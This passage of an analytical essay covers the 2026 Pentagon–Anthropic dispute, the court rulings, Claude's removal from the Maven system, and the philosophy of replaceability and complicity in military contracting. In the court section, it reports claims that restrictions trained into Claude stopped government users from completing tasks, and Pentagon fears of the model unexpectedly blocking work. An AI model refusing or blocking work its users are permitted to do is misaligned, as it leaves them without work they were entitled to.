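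The Pentagon objected less to the two limits than to a supplier setting them. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said that there was a lot of grey area around both limits, and that the military could neither negotiate individual uses with Anthropic nor risk Claude unexpectedly blocking something. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later testified that Anthropic had offered exceptions only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask for them.

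Amodei answered, in remarks reported by Fortune (2026), that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". This is true as long as both sides agree on what falls inside a category. If a defensive system shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person could approve each shot, someone has to decide whether it counts as a fully autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon did not want Anthropic to make that decision. Still, the two prohibitions had applied since Claude's first military use without causing a break between the two sides, and Judge Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, found no evidence that the company had sought any other control over operations.

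On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. At the same meeting he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", but if those vendors were just as good, he had little reason to compel Anthropic.

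Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove the company's products.

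### Two courts and two laws

The government applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Each side has won one case.

In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a military system. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation. Michael attached new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

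The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered a law that covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". In April it had refused to pause Anthropic's supply-chain risk label while the case went on. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court weighed the possible harm to "a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during a war. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

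The judges also read the technical evidence differently. Katsas stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government users from completing tasks more than once. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems, and that its two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Both can be right, since a company could train a model to refuse certain tasks before delivering it and have no control over it afterwards. That leaves the question of whether the Pentagon would notice such training. The Pentagon tests every new Claude model before using it, and according to Lin, the government never explained why those tests would fall short. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Replacing Claude with a rival's model therefore gave the Pentagon suppliers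 it trusted but did not remove the technical risk.

Another dispute concerned an Anthropic executive's question to a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might interfere. Katsas wrote that a dispute over an operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin noted that nobody had recorded what the executive was worried about, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the use. A commander could reasonably worry about such a question in wartime, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

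Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a narrower case for its position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a product that the military depends on. On this view, Google's exit was more acceptable than Anthropic's offer to stay, even though Anthropic was offering the Pentagon more.

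On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Seventeen former officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request, arguing that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

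For now, the two rulings leave roughly the arrangement MeriTalk described after the first decisions in the spring. Anthropic cannot have Pentagon contracts but can work with other agencies, and defence contractors can use Claude outside their Pentagon work. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not bring Claude back to Maven, because Lin's orders left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. The litigation will decide how severely the government may punish a company for refusing, but has much less bearing on whether the government can replace it.

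### What Claude did in Maven

Anthropic put Claude on classified networks through Palantir and Amazon. Until early 2026, it was the only large language model publicly known to be running there, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It ran on top of existing software, turned large numbers of reports into readable summaries and had no connection to weapons.

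Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post's sources, describes a role closer to combat. It reports that the Maven Smart System, with Claude built in, was producing targeting information and ranking targets in real time for the campaign against Iran. The two descriptions are compatible, because a model that sorts and summarises intelligence can strongly influence what a commander decides to strike, even if it doesn't launch weapons.

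*Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites sources who told CBS News in early March that the military was still using Claude in the war after the ban. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to comply, so this was less of a contradiction than some headlines suggested. Still, the military was fighting a major war with a product its leaders had just called a danger to national security. Amodei said he did not want to deprive troops of important tools during combat, and he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

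### Why the replacement took months

Putting a different model on a classified network can take minutes, and a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple". Palantir's platform could already accept other companies' models, as its 2024 contract required, but the Pentagon still had three slower jobs to do.

One obstacle was that any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could handle classified data. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office on such systems "takes months and months and months". Within hours of Hegseth's order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, but the Pentagon could not use them in Maven immediately.

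Another was rebuilding what depended on Claude. Maven used many prompts and workflows that its developers had built with Claude, according to Reuters reporting relayed in ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Developers adjust a prompt, the written instruction to a model, until that particular model responds well. For example, a workflow might have Claude pull locations out of intelligence reports and pass them to a map. If a new model writes the coordinates in a different format, the map step fails until someone fixes it. Contractors had the same problem, and their trade associations told Judge Lin that members would have to re-engineer the products they sold to the government.

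The users also had to learn the new model's mistakes. Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too much), worried that operators would keep checking for Claude's usual errors while its replacement made different ones. The people with the most elaborate workflows would have the most to relearn. No one has published error rates for Maven from before and after the change, so we can't tell how much this mattered.

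Among civilian agencies, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. They could stop quickly partly because it is easier to stop using a tool than to replace it. Several days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services was still asking its staff to work out which tasks depended on Claude. The Pentagon, which had built Claude into software it was using to fight a war, needed more than half a year.

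Some parts of the military moved faster than others. Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps said in an interview on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements on classified systems. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). That portal is for unclassified work, however, so its dates are weak evidence about Maven.

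### When did Claude leave Maven?

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. He said all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If "months" means at least two, Maven had moved by about 10 July, within four and a half months of Hegseth's order.

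On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. But the BBC's sources reportedly said Claude had still been in Maven about a week earlier, more than two weeks after Michael said it was gone. If so, the changeover in Maven took about seven months.

Both accounts could be true if they refer to different things. Palantir might have made another model the default in Maven by July but left some older Claude workflows running for users who had not rebuilt them. Michael could then reasonably have called the work "transitioned" while a soldier who still saw Claude on the screen reported that it was there. The services also moved at different speeds, so Claude may have remained on one network after it was removed from another.

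Otherwise one of the accounts is wrong. Michael had access to the facts, but he had also led the negotiations and written the memo that called Anthropic a threat, so he had good reason to present the change as quick and painless. The BBC's sources were anonymous and may have known about only part of the system. The missed deadline makes the later date somewhat more plausible. According to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean news report based on the BBC's, the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but overran because Claude was in so many systems. The Korean report puts the overrun at about two months, though only five weeks passed between the 180-day deadline and the BBC's story. Palantir's logs of which model answered each request would settle the matter, but they are not public.

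The Pentagon had Claude for much or all of the seven months, so it did not lose seven months of capability. Its losses were the work spent on switching, any mistakes made during the change, and any difference in quality afterwards.

A sudden withdrawal would have disrupted the Pentagon's work much more. Suppose Claude had disappeared on 27 February and the Pentagon had needed seven months to get an equivalent. By the method used earlier for Google, other suppliers would have made up 5 of the first 12 months lost (42%) and 53 of the first 60 (88%). But Anthropic could not have switched off the models already running on military systems, and it did not want to. Trump had also threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it failed to help during the phase-out.

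It is also not obvious that Anthropic's refusal caused the cost of switching. Claude would have stayed in Maven if either Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms or the Pentagon had accepted the two limits. Accepting the limits would have denied the military only uses that its agreements had never allowed. The break required both decisions, and the Pentagon chose to remove a working product.

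### Were the new models better?

Michael said the change had "been great". According to him, Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster" than either. He gave no test results, and he was the official responsible for the change.

Even if users did prefer ChatGPT, the comparison was probably unfair to Claude. To get a better Claude, the Pentagon has to wait for Anthropic to train a new model, then test and install it. By September, users were probably comparing a recent version of ChatGPT with a Claude model from before the break. To measure the effect of losing Anthropic, we would have to compare the new ChatGPT with the Claude model that Anthropic would have supplied by then.

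An unnamed official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent they can use it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's software, which did not allow users to build AI agents or connect the models to their email. GenAI.mil had never offered Claude, so the comparison doesn't show that the Pentagon's new models are worse than the one they replaced.

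The government's interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, is better evidence that the company had something its rivals lacked. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos. According to news reports cited by Judge Lin, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. Anthropic was promoting Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, so this is weak evidence about summarising intelligence in Maven, but it does suggest that other companies could not immediately replace everything Anthropic made.

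The safest conclusion is that the new models were good enough for the military to keep planning and fighting with Maven. It is unknown whether they were better or worse than Claude would have been, and the only people who have compared them inside Maven are employed by the organisation that made the change.

### What the successors agreed to

On 9 January, seven weeks before the break, Hegseth had ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Google accepted such terms for Gemini on classified networks. xAI presumably did the same, since the order applied to all suppliers.

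OpenAI's terms are less clear. According to Scientific American, the company first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added limits on surveillance after Sam Altman, its chief executive, faced a backlash from the public and his own staff. If those limits are as strict as Anthropic's, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI one of the two conditions over which it had expelled Anthropic.

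Amodei disagreed. In a leaked memo to his staff, written on the day of the break, he called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and said much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about them was lies. But he was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer, and he wrote before OpenAI added the limits, so we cannot judge the strength of those limits from his remarks.

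A clause that forbids illegal surveillance of Americans adds nothing to a contract for "all lawful purposes", because it only repeats the law. Anthropic objected that the law itself allows too much now that AI can analyse information on a far larger scale. To meet that objection, a contract would have to prohibit some surveillance that is currently legal. It would also need a way for someone outside the Pentagon to learn of a violation. Anthropic's own contract lacked this, since the company could not see how the military was using Claude.

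There is less doubt about autonomous weapons, where the Pentagon seems to have got from the successors what it had wanted from Anthropic. Scientific American mentions only surveillance limits in OpenAI's revised terms, and no published report shows Google or xAI getting a weapons prohibition that Anthropic was denied.

### Compared with Google's exit

| | Google, 2018–2019 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
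| Kind of refusal | Let its contract lapse, with nine months' notice | Offered to continue with two uses excluded; the Pentagon rejected the offer |
| Willing rivals | More than a dozen defence firms, plus Microsoft, Amazon, Clarifai and others | At least three: OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| Depth of integration | Vision models at an early stage, which another company could maintain | Part of Maven's workflows during a major war |
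| Time to replace | Probably a delay of zero to 13 months, with four as the middle estimate | About four to seven months in Maven; just over seven across the Pentagon |
| Terms the successors accepted | Mostly unknown; Clarifai agreed to develop facial recognition | "Any lawful use"; OpenAI later added limits on surveillance |
| Penalty for the firm | None known | Supply-chain label and exclusion from Pentagon contracts |

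The two replacement times measure different things. The Google figure is an estimate of how far Maven's vision models fell behind where they would have been if Google had stayed. The Anthropic figure is the time the Pentagon took to remove one product and install others, and it still had the old product during that time. The Anthropic figure is longer than the middle estimate for Google, but Anthropic's departure may still have hurt the military less.

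A few suppliers with a finished product can also replace a company faster than a dozen that would first have to build one. Not all of the dozen or more defence firms that offered to take over Google's work had its skills. In 2026 far fewer companies could build a leading language model, but three of them were ready to sell to the Pentagon, and their models could already do much of what Claude did.

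The Pentagon kept Google's models after Google left, but it removed Anthropic's even though Anthropic had offered to stay. Since Anthropic could not shut Claude down, the military could technically have kept running it for years, though it would have fallen further behind newer models. Much of the work in 2026 came from the decision to remove Claude completely, a step the Pentagon never had to take with Google's software.

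The clearest difference between the two cases is the penalty. Officials complained about Google, but there is no known sanction against it. Anthropic told the court that the full ban could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50–100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These were a litigant's forecasts, and Judge Lin's injunction prevented much of the damage. But more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban, and one of its partners switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. Such a penalty may affect other companies' willingness to refuse, which is a separate question from how quickly the Pentagon found a replacement.

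### Several models instead of one

Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", whether or not there was a dispute. His example was a model that falls behind its competitors and leaves troops with second-rate software, rather than a company's refusal. He said the department's main aim was now to have several models, because the leading model changes every month.

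The Pentagon might have done this anyway. It was already discussing Claude for GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, and Gemini was on the portal before ChatGPT and Grok arrived, so it wanted several suppliers for unclassified work before the break. The dispute probably made it move sooner on classified networks, where it had relied on Claude.

Having several suppliers makes the next refusal much less disruptive. If each company would refuse a given use with a probability of 0.3, as in the earlier example, relying on one supplier gives the Pentagon a 30% chance of having no model for that use. With three suppliers that decide independently, the chance is 2.7%. The Pentagon would also save most of the months it spent replacing Claude in 2026, because the remaining models would already have security approval and users who knew them. It would save less time if contractors built their workflows around one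 model, as they had with Claude.

The three companies may not decide independently, though. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit while their employers were taking over its work. If the Pentagon asked for something those employees would not accept, it could lose two of its three suppliers at once.

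## Whether it matters morally that someone else would have done it

After both refusals, the Pentagon found other companies to do the work. Some people draw a moral conclusion from this. If the drones were going to get computer vision anyway, they reason, Google could have kept its contract with a clear conscience, even if the work was wrong. Applied to Google's choice in 2018, this replaceability argument has two premises and two conclusions:

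1. An act is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.
2. If Google does not renew its contract, another company will do the same work.
3. So renewing the contract makes nothing worse.
4. So renewing the contract is not wrong.

Suppose for now that Google's protesting employees were right and Maven did more harm than good, since otherwise there is nothing to excuse.

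The argument that someone else would have done it seems to excuse far too much. Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, discussed a scientist who develops chemical weapons and British arms sales to South Africa, but he pointed out that someone is also always willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. If the argument excuses Google, it is hard to see why it doesn't excuse those people too. Glover still found it difficult to refute and accepted it for some cases.

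Premise 1 comes from consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its results are compared with the alternatives. People who reject that view can still use a weaker form of the argument. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, describes a version that concludes that if an act makes no difference to the outcome, the outcome gives you no reason to avoid it. You might have other reasons, such as a promise or a duty not to take part in wrongdoing.

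### Would the other company really do the same?

Premise 2 is a factual claim, and it is only roughly true for Google. Other companies took over the vision work, but probably with some delay. If the delay was four months, renewing the contract would have given the Pentagon four more months of better software. A consequentialist who thought the software harmful should count the harm done in those months against renewing. Replacement by other companies reduces the harm a company does by accepting, but eliminates it only if the replacement is complete.

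Glover thought the scientist's refusal could have important side effects even if someone else would do all the same work. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, while the person who takes it might otherwise have done nothing useful. Refusing on principle can also influence colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Google's engineers could likewise have spent their time on something else, and Google was famous enough for others to notice its decision. Glover's own example of someone whose refusal would matter in this way was Bertrand Russell.

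Side effects don't always count against taking the job. Glover imagined a scientist with no influence, a large family to support and little chance of finding other work. The side effects might favour that scientist taking the job, and Glover thought a consequentialist should admit it if they do.

People often try to rebut the argument by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thought that this fails once we describe the act fully. Google would have been building drone software that an equally capable company would otherwise have built. If every company in that position accepted the work, the result would be no worse than if they had refused. Leaving the other companies out of the description doesn't help, because what they do affects the result. A country that ignored how its enemies would behave, for example, might disarm alone and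 let them destroy it.

Glover argued that people are responsible for their share of a harm even when that share is too small to notice. In his example, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The following week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of 100 bowls instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but all of them still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch. Maven used hundreds of algorithms from many suppliers, so the same reasoning applies to an engineer who improves one of them slightly, even if that share of the programme seems too small to matter. It doesn't apply to a supplier whose exact contribution someone else would have made, because the total harm would have been the same without that supplier.

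### A small chance of a large effect

Google could not be certain in 2018 that another company would replace it, and a small chance of preventing a great harm can be a good reason to act. Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that it may be sensible to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not for a nuclear engineer to ignore the same chance of killing a million people.

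Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, builds a general reply to the replaceability argument's third step from this idea. He considers someone who buys a chicken at a supermarket. The butcher doesn't order a new bird for each customer, so most purchases have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise. But suppose that he orders a crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. One purchase in 25 then leads to 25 more chickens suffering. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold should expect to cause

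1/25 × 25 = 1

extra chicken to suffer, exactly as if the butcher had ordered one bird for each customer. The purchase will probably make no difference, but on average it does as much harm as it would if the link were direct.

The arithmetic depends on purchases adding up, so it doesn't carry over to Maven. If ten companies are willing to do one job, the Pentagon doesn't get ten times as much targeting. Google's acceptance would have decided whether Maven got its models only if every other capable company had refused. In the earlier example of five companies, the chance of that was about 0.8% if they decided independently and 18% if their decisions were linked. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the finished software would lead to 1,000 wrongful deaths. Accepting would then add 8 expected deaths in the first case and 180 in the second, both serious but well below 1,000.

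Kagan's critics have mainly questioned whether he can assume such convenient odds. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against this kind of reply, partly because supply chains contain buffers. If a shop regularly throws away unsold chickens, a customer may have good reason to think that sales are nowhere near the point where one more purchase would change the shop's order. The expected harm could then be much less than one chicken.

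The philosopher Julia Nefsky has written a series of papers, including *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), on the general problem of choices that could prevent serious harm if enough people made them, although no single choice seems to make a difference. Kagan claimed that every such case contains a threshold at which one act sets off the harm, even when each act changes things too little for anyone to notice. Nefsky replied in 2011 that he had drawn this conclusion too quickly. Removing grains one at a time can turn a heap of sand into a non-heap without any single grain obviously making the difference, and pain might build up in the same way. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but did not show his conclusion to be false.

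For a military contract, the dispute about heaps matters less than the odds that a refusal is decisive. A company either signs or doesn't, so it is clear which act might make the difference. But Google could not assume it had an average chance of being decisive, because its chance depended on who else was willing to do the work, and plenty of firms were. Refusing had almost no chance of stopping Maven but was quite likely to delay it by a few months. If Maven was harmful, Kagan's argument therefore gives Google a reason to refuse, mostly because of that delay.

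### Harm that several people do together

Parfit describes a case in which premise 1 has an absurd result. Two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. The victim would have died even if one of them had not fired, so neither man made things worse, and by premise 1 neither acted wrongly.

Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He then had to say whose acts belong in the set. When two gunmen each fire a fatal shot at the same person, the victim would have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with the death. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

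Microsoft and Clarifai fit this case well, since they seem to have worked on the same drone-video problem at the same time. If both produced working models, each could say that Maven would have had one without its help, just as each gunman can say that the victim would have died anyway. On Parfit's view, this does not excuse either company if the models did harm.

Google's choice fits less well. If Google had renewed its contract, the companies ready to replace it might have done nothing. Google would have been more like a gunman who shoots while another man waits behind him with a loaded gun. Most people would still call the shooting wrong, but the waiting man has not fired, so it is not obvious that the two men have harmed anyone together. He belongs in the group only if his willingness to shoot counts as an act.

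Parfit later withdrew his appeal to groups. *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), a rough draft, distinguishes what a person ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given what they have reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think that his shot would kill. Both therefore deserve as much blame as a successful murderer, even though neither shot changed the outcome. If each was certain that the other would shoot, the blame depends on why they fired and whether they had agreed to beforehand.

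On this later view, we should judge Google by what it had reason to believe in June 2018, not by what reporters later discovered about Xnor.ai or Microsoft. Parfit also thought that when holding back requires no sacrifice, even the slightest chance that enough others will hold back too is a sufficient reason to do so. Google did give something up by refusing, including the larger contracts it hoped for, so it would have had to weigh that chance against what it would lose.

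Some consequentialists accept the result that troubled Parfit. Chappell (2020), in *When is inefficacy objectionable*, considers someone who knows that everyone else is determined to cause a harm and will succeed whatever that person does. He says "the plainly correct verdict" is that this person may join in, because the fault lies with the others. He is more concerned about cases where everyone follows the theory correctly but together they still cause harm.

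The replaceability argument could easily allow military contractors to build something that none of them wants built. Suppose that Google, Microsoft and Amazon all opposed Maven, but each was sure that the other two would accept the work. The argument would permit all three to take it, and the Pentagon would get its software. Each company's belief would be true only because the others were using the same argument. They could avoid this by agreeing to refuse, but not if they treated their rivals' behaviour as fixed.

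### George and the keener rival

Bernard Williams attacks premise 1 more directly in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He imagines George, a chemist in poor health with small children, who cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would otherwise go to a man with no scruples who would pursue the research more zealously.

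Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total happiness they produce, should tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He objected that utilitarians make George as responsible for what his rival would do as for what he does himself, and leave out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does".

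Williams's deeper complaint concerned integrity, by which he meant the connection between people's actions and the commitments they have built their lives around. If George must drop his opposition to these weapons whenever a keener rival appears, other people's plans determine what he does. A utilitarian can include George's bad feelings about the job in the calculation, and will usually find that they weigh very little, but Williams's objection was not about those feelings. He thought that someone who treats his moral convictions as one more source of discomfort has already stopped taking them seriously.

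Williams thought that integrity could sometimes be outweighed. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can save 19 of 20 prisoners by shooting the other one himself. If he refuses, soldiers will kill all 20. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. He suggested that it might matter that the people at risk are real and present, whereas George's research would threaten people who are distant or hypothetical. Google was more like George in that respect, because nobody in 2018 could point to particular people who would live if it renewed its contract.

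Glover was not persuaded. He compared people who protect their integrity at others' expense to an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel tries to pull her out of a lake of fire with an onion, but the onion breaks when she kicks away other sinners trying to escape with her. Glover also thought that we confuse judging people with judging acts. In his view, we can admire someone who cannot bring himself to shoot a prisoner and still think he should have done it, though we should admire him less if he refuses because he has read an article about preserving his integrity.

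Glover's criticism is strong in Jim's case, because 19 more people would die if he refused. It is weaker in George's, because his taking the job would only slow the research a little, and weaker still if he would work as fast as his rival. If a replacement would do exactly the same work, refusing leaves nobody else worse off, so a critic can't call it selfish for harming others. The case for respecting someone's integrity is therefore strongest when the replaceability argument is supposed to permit the work.

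Williams's argument about George applies better to Google's engineers than to Google itself, because it concerns what a person's life is about, and a corporation has no life in that sense. It gives an engineer who opposes Maven a good reason to leave the project even if a colleague will take over the same afternoon. It also gives Google's management a reason to let the engineer leave without punishment, but it doesn't show that the company should give up the contract, since other employees may have no objection. To conclude that, we would have to treat a company's declared principles as its own commitments. Google published its principles only in June 2018, after it had decided to leave Maven, and by 2026 it was supplying models for "any lawful purpose". This record is poor evidence that the company had built itself around those principles.

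### Complicity

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others carry out, and it applies to companies more easily than integrity does. The philosophers who have written most about it disagree on whether a person's contribution has to make a difference to the outcome for that person to be complicit.

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher, argued in his book *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference their part makes. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would still have burned if any one of them had been absent, but Kutz held that each crew member who meant to contribute was accountable for the destruction.

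Google knowingly and intentionally built software for a military drone programme. On Kutz's view, it would therefore share accountability for the wrongs Maven was designed to carry out, and it would not matter that Amazon had competed for the job. It is less clear which project Google meant to join. Google called the work non-offensive, while Cukor wanted help with targeting. If Google sincerely believed it was helping analysts watch video, it intended to join a narrower project than the one the Pentagon had in mind. An engineer who improved TensorFlow without knowing that Maven used it didn't join either project.

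Kutz's view explains why the gunmen and the bomber crews are not innocent, but it doesn't help much in comparing a minor supplier with a central one. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked in humanitarian aid, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat blame more as a matter of degree. They multiply how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for helping and how much the help contributes, then add blame for sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. The table applies their main factors to Google.

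| Factor | Google's role in Maven |
|---|---|
| How bad the main wrong is | Disputed: serious if Maven led to wrongful strikes, nothing if it mostly spared bystanders |
| Voluntariness | High: Google sought the contract and nobody forced it to sign |
| Knowledge | Partial: Google knew the software was for drone video, but the Pentagon's public aims were narrower than its private ones |
| Centrality to the wrong | Low: other companies could build similar models, with some delay |
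| Closeness to the wrong | Moderate: the software labelled objects, and military staff decided what to strike |
| Reversibility | Low: the Pentagon kept Google's models after the company left |
| Shared purpose | Weak: Google wanted cloud business and a foothold in defence |

Replaceability affects only one factor, centrality, so it reduces Google's share of the blame, perhaps by a lot, but doesn't remove it. Lepora and Goodin also count help that might have been essential, even if it turned out not to be. A company usually can't be certain that a rival would have stepped in, so it can't reduce its contribution to nothing by pointing to one afterwards.

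The usual debate about Google's exit overlooks that its work on Maven was hard to undo, which counts against the company. If the work was wrong, Google was still complicit in the use of its models in Afghanistan in 2019, despite its refusal in 2018.

Lepora and Goodin argue that an act can be complicit in wrongdoing and still be right. An aid agency that feeds refugees in a camp run by killers may be helping the killers, but it may still be right to stay because the refugees would otherwise starve. This leaves room for a company to make a more ambitious defence of taking military work, by arguing that its presence could make things better.

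### "Better us than them"

The older chemist in Williams's story was making this defence. He wanted George to take the job, and did not merely think him free to, because the other candidate's zeal alarmed him. A scrupulous company could likewise argue that it has a duty to accept Pentagon contracts before a less careful competitor does.

William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, made a related argument about careers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He argued that someone might do more good by taking a well-paid but morally controversial job and donating much of the salary than by working for a charity. If she turns the job down, another applicant will do whatever harm comes with it and will probably donate much less. MacAskill later became more cautious. He and Benjamin Todd advised that, in almost all cases, people should avoid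 careers that directly cause serious harm, even when they expect to do greater good.

MacAskill's worker does good with the money she earns, whereas a company that says "better us than them" usually claims that it would do the work itself differently. That claim justifies taking the contract only if the rival is likely to take it otherwise and to do more harm with it. The company must also be able to act on its scruples after signing, so the customer has to accept its limits or leave it real discretion, and the company must be willing to leave if the customer stops doing so. The improvement also has to outweigh any harm the company adds by being good at its job.

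Google might have failed this last condition. George would have reduced the harm by being less productive than his rival, whereas Cukor wanted Google because he thought it was the best. A more skilled supplier would have made Maven safer if the main danger was that bad software would mislabel civilians, but worse if it was that the military would find and strike too many targets.

A company could try to copy George by deliberately working slowly. Glover considered a scientist who takes the weapons job and does just enough to avoid being fired. He warned that constant deceit is hard to confine to one part of a person's life, and that self-disgust can wear down the morality that was supposed to justify the deceit. A simpler objection applies to a contractor, which would be cheating its customer when soldiers might rely on the result.

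The most common objection to the argument that a worse company would take the work is that every bidder can make it. If Google and Microsoft would each replace the other, at most one of them can be right that its rival would do more harm. But both companies and their employees have a financial reason to believe that the other would do more harm. A government could recruit each company by warning it about the other. If both accept, neither has limited the work, and the Pentagon has more suppliers to choose from.

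This shows that the claim is easy to abuse, not that it is always false, since one of two rivals may be more careful. But a company's opinion of its own scruples is very weak evidence, so outsiders should ask for evidence that a less scrupulous company would find harder to provide. Written limits on use would be good evidence, especially if someone outside the company could check them. A record of giving up profitable work over those limits would be better.

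By that standard, Anthropic had a stronger claim in 2026 than Google had in 2018. It gave up the Pentagon's business rather than drop its two prohibitions. But the Pentagon's demand removed the reason for staying. Without the prohibitions, Anthropic would have supplied Claude on much the same terms as its rivals, and could have claimed to be better only if its model was safer.

Google never found out whether the Pentagon would accept limits on its Maven work. Clarifai worked on facial recognition, which Google's staff might have resisted. This is some evidence that, in 2018, it could have been better for Google to do the work than to leave it to others. But the terms Google had accepted by 2026 make it doubtful that its restraint would have lasted.

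### If Maven was good

Suppose instead that Maven did more good than harm, because it helped analysts notice bystanders and protected troops. Critics could then blame Google for refusing the work, but the same argument applies, because the refusal made nothing worse if another supplier did the same work.

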